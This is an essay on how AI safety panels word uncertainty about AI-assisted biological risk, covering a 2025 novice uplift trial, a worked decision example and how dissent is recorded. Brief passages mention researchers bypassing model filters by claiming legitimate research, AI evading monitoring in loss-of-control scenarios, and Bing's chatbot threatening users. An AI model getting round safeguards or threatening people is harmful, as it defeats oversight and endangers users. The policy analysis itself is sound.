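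Negative words such as "unlikely" can also make readers think that scientists agree less. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. People who read that an outcome was "unlikely" thought there was less scientific consensus behind the statement than people who read that it had "a small probability". If a panel writes that a novice is "unlikely" to succeed with AI's help, some readers may think the experts are divided. "A small probability, below 10%" would be safer, provided the panel has grounds for the number.

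Nobody can measure how often readers misunderstand the AI panels' own terms, such as "substantial" and "poorly understood", because these terms have no official meaning. Budescu and his colleagues could measure this for "likely" by comparing people's answers with its official meaning.

### One trial, three honest summaries

Even with good data, drafters have to choose what to write about it. The best public example is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It is probably the uplift study that Bengio and colleagues had mentioned as unfinished, since both received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

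Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills of concern, with no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

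The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core set of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed it. The ratio of the two rates, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, so the AI group succeeded about four-fifths as often. But nine successes are very few, and one more in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

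The other results, however, slightly favored the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. In the task with the largest gap, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a single statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

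An honest drafter could turn this into a reassuring sentence:

> In the largest trial of its kind, access to AI did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

Or an alarming one:

Novices using AI did better than novices using only the internet at 21 of 22 stages. The trial's results do not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of finishing.

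Both drafts are accurate. The reassuring drafter reported the main outcome but not how little nine successes can prove. The alarming drafter used the secondary results and the upper end of the confidence interval, and left out that slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

Both sentences also report what the data could not exclude. "Did not significantly increase" means that AI may have had no effect, and "could not exclude" a doubling means that it may have had a large one. A drafter could use either sentence to report the same numbers, but Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that framing a finding to avoid false alarms emphasizes different information than framing it to avoid missed dangers.

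A specific summary leaves less room for it:

In a randomised trial from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a core set of proxy tasks. Of those with leading AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Confidence in this estimate is low because only nine people finished, and the trial did not test later models.

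This version specifies the user, the task, the baseline, the size of the effect, the date and the level of confidence, because leaving out any of them would mislead some readers.

Who the users were matters here. About 81% of these novices were undergraduates, and half came from biological science fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The results also can't show what AI adds for experts, who are better placed to spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI can do so well on expert-written tests and help novices so little. Although the AI group could use o3, the model that did so well on the virology test, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

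Without a description of the task, a reader might assume that completing it meant producing a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate pieces, so success in the trial falls well short of success outside it. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial as a guide to the worst case, partly because people may get more help from newer models and from software that connects AI to laboratory tools.

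The baseline is probably the most important detail to keep and the easiest to omit. "With AI, 69% of novices completed one of the tasks" sounds much less frightening when readers also know that 55% completed the same task without AI, which makes the uplift about 14 percentage points.

The date shows readers which models the result covers. By December 2026 these models are more than a year old, and the trial cannot show what their successors add. A panel that reports the finding in the present tense, as a fact about what AI does for novices, makes a claim that nobody has tested.

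Confidence is the hardest element to write because it requires judgement as well as copying. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people did that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A drafter who writes "low confidence" and explains why lets readers see that the trial is poor evidence of either safety or danger.

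A drafter also has to decide which results come first. The safest rule is to lead with the outcome the researchers registered before seeing the data, and to label anything else as secondary or exploratory. Otherwise it is too easy to pick results that fit a preferred conclusion. For instance, among the people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's lead on one task was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That result is worth reporting, but on its own it would give a false picture of a trial with many comparisons, most of which showed no significant difference.

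The trial does not settle the companies' earlier doubts. The model families that participants could use included that of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards because its tests were inconclusive. After eight weeks and 153 people, the upper end of the interval was still 2.62, so a company could not have used the result to exclude a doubling of novices' success.

Specific wording can fit in an executive summary even if there is room for only one sentence on biology: "In a 2025 trial, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% with only the internet completed proxy laboratory tasks; too few finished to exclude a doubling." That sentence has 26 words, one fewer than the Safety Report's executive summary uses to say that developers could not exclude the possibility of helping novices.

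## Advising on action before the evidence is complete

A health minister who learns that a trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success still has to decide what to do this year. The minister could now require safeguards that turn out to be pointless, or wait for a bigger trial and learn too late that the country needed them. Both AI panels call this problem the evidence dilemma but describe it differently.

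### Two versions of the dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In their introduction, they go a little further and write that early measures could be "ineffective or even harmful". They say the dilemma arises because scientists don't understand AI systems well enough and because developers know things about their systems that governments don't.

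They also describe a kind of rule that may already be going out of date. Some governments decide which models need extra risk management based on how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since made models more capable by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A government with such a threshold in law may now be applying extra scrutiny to the wrong models. Major legislation usually takes years, so correcting this could be slow.

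The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI focuses almost entirely on the danger of waiting. It writes that policymakers need evidence to make informed decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late to make them". The Panel mentions the alternative of deciding now with "insufficient scientific grounding", but it doesn't explain what harm a premature rule might do. The UN text therefore presents a stronger case for early action than the Safety Report does, even though the Panel cites the Safety Report for the idea.

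The UN Panel adds that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable", a line that could easily reassure readers too much. The line ends a section on measuring AI, after a list of ways to improve measurement: harder tests that change over time, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release. These would help establish what a model can do, but they would do much less to show whether a novice could use it to cause an outbreak. The Panel lists that question separately, among those it can't yet answer with confidence.

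### Older versions of the problem

The problem is much older than general-purpose AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town could easily have kept cars out in 1900, but nobody could have foreseen the traffic then. By the time the traffic was unbearable, people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

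The UN Panel's version of the dilemma is close to Collingridge's. Bengio and colleagues add the worry that governments may get stuck with a bad rule as well as a bad technology. Collingridge's advice covers both cases. He thought decision makers would often be wrong about new technologies and should therefore prefer choices they could easily correct.

The precautionary principle goes further because it is a rule about what governments should do. Its best-known form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. Under the declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe.

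How a government should respond when developers "could not exclude" that their models would help novices depends heavily on which version of the precautionary principle it follows. Under a strong version, these developers have not met their burden of proof, so they must add safeguards or hold the model back. Under the Rio version, the government can't use the developers' doubt as a reason to delay, but it must still ask whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

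The evidence dilemma doesn't include either kind of rule, which is consistent with the two panels' promise not to recommend policy. Governments have to set the rule themselves, and to do so they need at least rough numbers for the risk and the cost.

### A decision over ten years

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks over the next ten years. The safeguards avert 10 units of loss a year if the risk is serious and none if it isn't. They cost 1 unit a year either way, so the country gains a net 9 units a year if the risk is serious and loses 1 if it isn't.

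For a single year, the safeguards break even if there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious, because a 10% chance of averting 10 units of harm is worth the 1 unit they cost. The government could therefore be right to pay for them even if it thinks the risk is probably negligible.

Now suppose that the chance is 20%, and that research will show for certain after one year whether the risk is serious.

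If the government acts now and can never reverse its decision, it gains 1 unit a year on average (20% of 10, minus the cost of 1), or 10 units over ten years.

If the government waits for the research, it gains nothing in the first year. There is a 20% chance that the research shows a serious risk, in which case the government gains 9 units a year for the next nine years, or 81 units. If the research shows no serious risk, the government does nothing and loses nothing. On average, waiting yields 16.2 units (20% of 81).

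If a government acts now but can stop after a year, it gains an average of 1 unit in the first year and then has the same prospects as one that waited, for a total of 17.2 units.

| Chance that the risk is serious | Act now, with no way to stop | Wait a year, then decide | Act now, and stop if the risk is not serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 4.05 | 3.55 |
| 20% | 10 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 60% | 50 | 48.6 | 53.6 |

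At 5%, the government does best to wait. At 20%, it should act now as long as it can stop later. At 60%, even acting irreversibly is better than waiting. The threshold between waiting and acting reversibly is still 10%, because the two policies differ only in what happens during the first year.

**Reversibility.** At 20%, the option to stop is worth 7.2 units, much more than the 1 unit that separates acting reversibly from waiting. But the option is worth something only if the government would use it. Agencies hire staff to run a programme, companies sell equipment for it, and ministers fear being blamed if they cancel it just before an outbreak. If there is more than about a 14% chance that the government would keep useless safeguards for the full ten years, it would do better to wait. An expiry date helps because safeguards that lapse after a year unless parliament renews them are much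 easier to drop than safeguards that parliament must vote to repeal.

Delay can also have irreversible consequences. The UN Panel warns that mistakes "are not always reversible", but doesn't specify whether it means acting too soon or too late. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Suppose a company releases such a model during the year of waiting, so that later safeguards can avert only 4 units of loss a year instead of 10. At a 20% chance of serious risk, the value of waiting then falls from 16.2 to 5.4, which is less than the value of acting with no way to stop.

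Waiting did well in the example because research settled the question in a year. If research takes five years, waiting yields only 9 units, slightly less than an irreversible decision to act now. If research never settles the question and the government keeps waiting, it gains nothing.

Evidence on biological weapons may well stay incomplete, because legal limits and secrecy hold back the studies that would help most. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a government that waited a few months for evidence on AI and software flaws learned a great deal. The UN Panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and then fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models. Nobody publishes a similar monthly count for biology.

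Even a year without an attack would be weak evidence. The 10 units of loss in the example are an average, and a serious risk could easily produce many quiet years and then one terrible one. If the government had safeguards during those years, it also couldn't tell whether they had worked or had never been necessary.

A minister who reads that developers "could not exclude" helping novices can't tell whether the chance of a serious risk is 2% or 40%, and so doesn't know which row of the table applies. The 10% break-even point also depends on the invented numbers. The break-even chance is the yearly cost of the safeguards divided by the yearly loss they would avert if the risk were serious. If that loss were a thousand times the cost, the government would break even at 0.1%. A panel that can't estimate the probability of an attack might still be able to help estimate the costs and possible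 losses, so that ministers would at least know how high the probability needs to be to justify the safeguards.

### What developers did in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added biological safeguards to their models in 2025 without proof of danger. The October 2025 Key Update to the Safety Report, which the UK government published, describes the added protections as "a precautionary measure" and notes that the evidence about real-world risks was incomplete.

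The companies had prepared for this by writing rules for themselves. In these "if-then" commitments, a company promises to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's "High capability" level covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

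Anthropic's protections were limits on use, aimed specifically at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter internal security to stop anyone stealing the model. OpenAI's protections were similar. Filters of the type the companies used check both users' requests and the model's answers.

A company that adds a filter now can relax it if later tests are reassuring. The case for precaution is stronger for security against theft. A company can't get a stolen model back, so even good evidence is of little use if it arrives after the theft.

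The companies may have acted on a very small chance of harm, so their behaviour doesn't show that they thought the risk was probably serious. A filter that causes a loss of 0.1 units a year and would avert a loss of 10 breaks even if the yearly chance of the larger loss is 1%. A company's gains and losses also differ from society's. A company might add a filter too readily because it may hardly notice the harm to medical research when the filter blocks legitimate biologists. It might also act too slowly, because most of the losses from an outbreak would fall on people unconnected with the company, while a competitor could gain customers by releasing its own model sooner.

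A government also can't assume that the companies have dealt with the problem. Researchers have bypassed some models' filters simply by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A company's filters don't affect other companies' models, and users can remove them from open-weight models. The UN Panel adds that developers still define their own danger thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The companies showed that it is possible to act before the evidence is complete, but they decided for everyone else how much evidence was enough.

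### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the argument about when governments should step in concerns the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

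Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both statements as examples of a wider movement that they think can set too high a standard of evidence. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if governments want to adopt "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

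The ten-year example partly supports Bommasani's group. If research will settle the question in a year, an irreversible decision to act is better than waiting only when the chance of a serious risk is above about 53%. That high threshold is right for a policy that a government can't undo. But reversible safeguards are justified when the chance is only 10%, so it would be a mistake to apply the same standard to both.

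Casper and colleagues focus on how evidence is produced. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. And people take too much comfort from a good record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. A government that acts only on the evidence it already has will therefore systematically neglect some risks, and an unprecedented biological attack is likely to be one of them.

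Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it didn't list. But the history can't settle the argument about biology, because a company can ask for more evidence in bad faith and still be right that the evidence is limited.

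Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food policy, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is also a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation gives people information they would otherwise lack.

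They list 15 process measures for AI, including registration of advanced models with governments, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United Kingdom only one. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have since begun to introduce such measures.

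Suppose the research in the ten-year example will produce an answer only if the government first spends 0.1 units on a reporting rule. A government that waits for evidence gains nothing without the rule, however long it waits, but gains 16.1 units with it if the chance of serious risk is 20%. A very cheap rule can therefore be worth a lot if it produces evidence that would not otherwise exist.

That is probably too optimistic for biology. A reporting rule can reveal evidence that a company already has, but it can't replace a trial that nobody has run. As a partial answer to secrecy, Casper and colleagues propose giving governments the full documents and the public a redacted version. A health ministry might then learn much more about biological risk. The panels might not, and they couldn't publish it if they did, so their wording could stay as vague as it is now.

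There is still a good case for requiring the records, because companies otherwise have a reason not to create them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They concede that some of the measures would burden developers and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They make a strong reply to the second objection by arguing that a government that passes a stricter rule because of what it has learned is making policy based on evidence.

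Bommasani's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than their dispute suggests. The 2024 article called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as draw on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which followed Newsom's veto, recommended outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, all of which are on the list of 15. The two sides still seem to differ on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts the models themselves.

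Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in a passage from *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote. They argue that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can do, isn't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. They weren't writing about biological weapons, but the same objection could apply to the 20% in the example.

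The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes resilience as an alternative to betting on one forecast. It recommends that governments prefer measures that limit the damage across many possible futures.

Biology suits early action well because some defences would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Bengio and colleagues list less transmission of disease indoors, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and safer laboratories. They also mention wider disease surveillance. Suppose that surveillance costs 1 unit a year and averts 10 units of losses if the AI risk is serious, and 0.8 if it isn't, because it also catches natural outbreaks. It would break even at about a 2% chance that the risk is serious, compared with 10% for safeguards that only work against AI-assisted attacks. A government could therefore justify paying for surveillance while the AI risk was still disputed.

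But governments can't avoid probabilities altogether, because money for antivirals could also pay for hospital beds. A government that declines to estimate a risk and then does nothing about it has in effect decided that the chance is too low to justify acting. Antivirals and surveillance also help mainly after an outbreak has begun, so they are a poor reason to skip a cheap measure that might prevent one.

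Several people in this dispute worked on the 2026 Safety Report. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were in its writing group. Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Gaël Varoquaux, who had co-written the 2024 article with Bommasani, were senior advisers. Casper's co-authors David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are not listed as contributors. People with these different views could all accept a formula that gives equal weight to acting too early and acting too late, which may be part of its appeal. There is no public record of who proposed it or whether anyone objected.

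### The Secretary-General's "do not wait"

At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) on 1 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was not obliged to be neutral, told governments, "Do not wait." He drew what he called a single lesson from the UN Panel's report: if countries let AI develop further without agreeing on common rules, they and their citizens will lose influence over where it leads. In a United Nations (2026) press release issued the same day, he said that the consequences of waiting were getting worse. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week, he described the spread of AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations.

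The Panel's co-chairs took a different position at the same launch. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa admitted that this might sound like a "cop-out", but argued that people can use a report without prescriptions in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

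The Panel doesn't always follow this rule. It writes that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It makes no comparable statement about biological weapons.

A minister should therefore not treat "do not wait" as the Panel's advice on biological safeguards. Guterres was talking about shared rules for AI in general, and the Panel states in a disclaimer that its report does not represent the views of the United Nations. In an explainer on the report, UN News (2026) wrote that policymakers need reliable scientific data "before introducing regulations", whereas the Panel had written only that they need evidence to make informed decisions. The word "before" turns a description of a difficulty into something like a rule. Governments could quote UN News to justify delay or Guterres to justify action.

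Guterres may still be right. In the ten-year example, a government should not wait if the chance of a serious risk is above 10% and its decision is reversible, or if acting is the only way to get evidence. It should wait if the chance is 5% and good research is a year away. The panels can't decide between these cases on scientific grounds alone, partly because nobody knows the probability and partly because someone has to judge how much avoiding an outbreak is worth.

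They could, however, tell ministers more about the conditions that matter, such as which measures a government can undo and what evidence is likely to arrive. The trial of 153 novices in 2025 took about eight months from its first session to publication, so another trial might answer some questions fairly soon. A neutral passage on biology might read:

Developers can add filters to a model before release and relax them later, but they cannot recall an open-weight model. A larger trial could measure within about a year how much current AI systems help novices with proxy tasks, though it could not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

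A minister could learn from this passage that filters are fairly safe to try early, that a decision about open-weight models may be impossible to reverse, and that waiting a year would answer only part of the question. The passage doesn't recommend any policy.

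## Recording disagreement among experts and governments

Experts on a panel may not all agree with its statement that AI "could" help novices, but a minister who reads it may assume they do. In a hypothetical panel of 40, 30 members think AI gives novices real help in a laboratory, and the other ten think it gives them almost none. The panel could deal with this split in several ways.

| Form | What might appear in print | What the minister learns |
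|---|---|---|
| Named dissent | "Dr Lind and nine other members disagree, because novices still fail at hands-on work." | Who objects, how many they are and why |
| Footnote | "Some members consider this finding too strong." | Which sentence is in dispute, but not the reason |
| Sentence on the wider debate | "Experts disagree, mainly about whether written advice can replace practice." | What the argument is about |
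| General disclaimer | "Members may not accept every point." | Somebody may object to something |
| Chair's note | "In my view, the latest results make this more likely." | What the chair thinks |
| Omission | No sentence about novices | Nothing |
| Refusal to take part | A name missing from the list of contributors | Somebody stayed out, perhaps for an unrelated reason |

"Experts disagree" describes the whole field, so a minister can't tell whether the panel's own members were on both sides or all on one. A chair's note, such as the one Bengio added to the January 2025 Safety Report, gives one member's view and leaves the others' unknown. Disagreement is hardest to detect when the panel omits a sentence, because readers can't tell whether the members argued over it or never thought of it.

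### Signed objections and reported debates

The 2024 rules for the Safety Report let nominees record an objection in a footnote or appendix. According to the UK government's summary of the rules, the report should also acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree, and present the debate objectively.

The 2026 edition reports many debates, but signed objections are much harder to find. Its contents list shows no appendix of differing views, and the sections on biology and loss of control include no objection from a nominee. Nominees may not have had the option to record one by then, since Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' role as technical feedback only.

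It is less clear whether any nominee objected to the May 2024 interim version. The UK government said that version highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", but dissent could mean a nominee's signed objection or a split among researchers. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described only a split among researchers, who differed on how likely AI was to cause large-scale unemployment, help terrorists or escape human control. The article doesn't mention an objection by any nominee, but that doesn't prove there was none.

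Some disagreement may never reach the writers. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland, said he had worked as a conduit for the country's AI experts. This may bring in more knowledge, but those experts may well disagree with each other, and a nominee who combined their comments into one national response would hide the split from the Chair. There is no evidence that Seoighe did this.

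The UN Panel has an explicit mandate to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Bengio seemed to take this seriously before the writing began. In a discussion on 20 February 2026, which Digital Watch transcribed in *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), he said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, don't always agree even on how to interpret existing research. He concluded that a synthesis had to "recognize the uncertainty and the divergences that exist".

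The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI records disagreement unevenly. In a box on deepfakes and elections, the Panel writes that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and that others contest this, but it doesn't explain why. It then concludes that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern", which leans towards the first view without addressing the objections to it.

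The Panel's treatment of economic growth is much better, because it draws on a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The economists' median estimate was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement in the survey was within each scenario, so people who imagined the same pace of AI progress still disagreed about its effect on the economy.

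At the United Nations briefing on the report, Bengio gave a different explanation, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they disagree about where AI is heading. That was mostly not the reason, at least among the people surveyed. If a co-chair can misjudge why experts disagree even when his own report has the data, panels probably shouldn't guess at the reasons. Neither panel's passage on biological weapons cites a comparable survey.

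### Loss of control and biology compared

The Safety Report's section on loss of control shows that its writers can describe a dispute in detail when they choose to. Loss of control means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice, or not at all.

Bengio and colleagues state that experts disagree about how likely and how severe this could be. They cite six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that such outcomes are implausible. The sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

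The writers also explain that the two camps disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. They organise much of the section around these questions, so a reader who thinks monitoring will work can go straight to the evidence on whether models can evade it.

The summary box describes the spread of opinion only as "varies greatly", with no range of probabilities and no indication of how many experts hold each view. The passage cites six sources for one side and four for the other, but those counts don't show how expert opinion is divided. Readers can still learn what the disagreement is and what kind of evidence might change someone's mind.

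The corresponding sentence on biology, about whether AI mainly helps experts or novices, gives much less detail. It appears near the end of the section, under "Evidence gaps", with one citation for the whole debate and no reasons for either view.

That sentence alone would represent the section unfairly. The section also contains the two claims attributed to "some experts", the uplift studies with conflicting results, and the choice over open biological AI tools, though the writers don't say who favours which side.

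The section doesn't clearly state that these are disagreements, and the word "disagree" doesn't appear in it. Its opening summary box refers to "substantial uncertainty", whereas the box on loss of control has a bullet point on the division among experts. An official who reads only the boxes will conclude that experts are divided about losing control of AI, but that on biology they are all waiting for better data.

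If a panel's report leaves out a disagreement among experts, a ministry could pay for a study that just gives both sides something else to argue about. If the ministry knew about the disagreement, it could first ask the experts what result would change their minds.

There are innocent explanations for the difference. Loss of control on this scale hasn't happened, so much of the literature consists of arguments about the future, and a fair summary has to describe the opposing camps. In biology, there are test scores and trials to report, and these take up space. Secrecy could also matter, because fully explaining why some experts expect novices to fail might require identifying the steps they get wrong, which would be an information hazard.

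The section is more compressed than it needed to be, but there is no evidence that anyone suppressed a view.

The compression has a cost, because the answer affects policy. If AI mainly helps trained people, filters that keep novices out will miss much of the problem, and a ministry might do better to look at access to specialised tools. If AI mainly helps novices, the filters matter more. A fuller version could still avoid any sensitive detail:

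> Some experts expect AI mainly to help trained people, who can tell when an answer is wrong. Others expect it to matter more for novices, who have no colleague to ask for practical advice. A trial that gave both groups the same harmless tasks could help settle the disagreement.

The reasons in this draft are illustrative, and a panel would have to check that the two camps actually give them. The same edition already follows this pattern in its pages on jobs, where Bengio and colleagues trace economists' disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

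### A disclaimer that applies to every sentence

The UN Panel's disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" is honest, but it applies to every sentence, so it doesn't show readers which ones are disputed.

Suppose the report contains 200 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five, making 200 objections. The objections could be spread evenly, one per finding, so that 39 members support every finding, or they could all fall on the same ten findings, so that half the Panel rejects each of those. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, so a minister could not tell from it whether 39 members or 20 supported the sentence on biology.

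The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Ressa described closer agreement at the United Nations briefing, where she said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". That may be true of the main themes, but it can't be assumed of individual sentences if the members decline to vouch for every one.

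The Safety Report's disclaimer is even less informative because it contains no statement that the contributors broadly agree with the text, though it does make the Chair ultimately responsible for the report.

Several outsiders have asked the UN Panel to be more open about how it handles disagreement. In February, the United Kingdom wanted the Panel to publish rules that included how members would manage differences of opinion. After the report came out, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* called for a published method that covers how the Panel decides when members disagree. Such a method would be useful, but it wouldn't show readers which findings were contested. For that, they would need a mark beside those findings or a count of the members who supported each one.

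### Governments that stayed out or voted no

The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues lists 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The United States is not among them. In July 2025 the UK government still described a panel drawn from 30 nations.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. It remained unclear whether the government disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

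No public source connects the decision with the pages on biology, and the government's absence is not evidence of what American scientists thought of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies whose safety tests those pages describe, reviewed the draft, and researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it.

At the UN, the United States went further and openly opposed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the Panel itself. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result and the speeches.

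| Position | States | Reason given in the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| For | 117, including Russia and China | Supporters mentioned scientific independence and a fair role for developing countries |
| Against | United States | The Panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence |
| Against | Paraguay | None recorded |
| Abstained | Ukraine | A possible conflict of interest involving the expert nominated by Russia |
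| Abstained | Tunisia | None recorded |

America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favour, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Seventy-two of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no position.

A vote tally doesn't show why a government abstained. Ukraine, for example, abstained without opposing scientific advice on AI. Its representative supported the Panel's creation but objected to one of the 40 people on the list, who he said had links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Because the vote was on the whole list, Ukraine couldn't reject one name and accept the rest.

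The vote took place almost five months before the Panel's report came out, so none of these governments could have been objecting to its findings on biology. Two of the Panel's members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are from the United States, despite the American vote. Their membership doesn't imply that their government supports the Panel, or that they share its objections.

### How much disagreement to print

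Panels have decent reasons to smooth over their differences. According to Digital Watch, Bengio said in the February discussion that a synthesis is meant to give political debates a basis of shared understanding. Governments can hardly use a text as common ground if every page lists who rejected what. Press coverage also tends to focus on visible disagreement. Computer Weekly led its account of the 2024 interim report with the experts' differences, although the experts broadly agreed that governments needed to understand AI better.

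Naming dissenters can also make a small minority seem larger than it is. If 39 members accept a finding and one rejects it, the headline "Experts are split" is technically defensible but misleading. Naming the dissenter also makes it easier for a government or company that dislikes the finding to find someone to quote.

Members may also need protection. An expert who signs an objection about weapons might offend their employer or government, and Ukraine's complaint shows that governments already examine members' affiliations. Experts who expect trouble for signing may stay quiet, so a rule requiring names could reduce recorded dissent.

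But smoothing over disagreement discards information a minister could use. Suppose 30 members put the chance of a serious biological risk at 1% and ten put it at 20%. The average is 5.75%, below the 10% at which safeguards broke even in the earlier ten-year example. A minister who saw only the average would reject the safeguards, unaware that a quarter of the panel thought they were well worth the money. Seeing the split would make the minister want to hear why before deciding.

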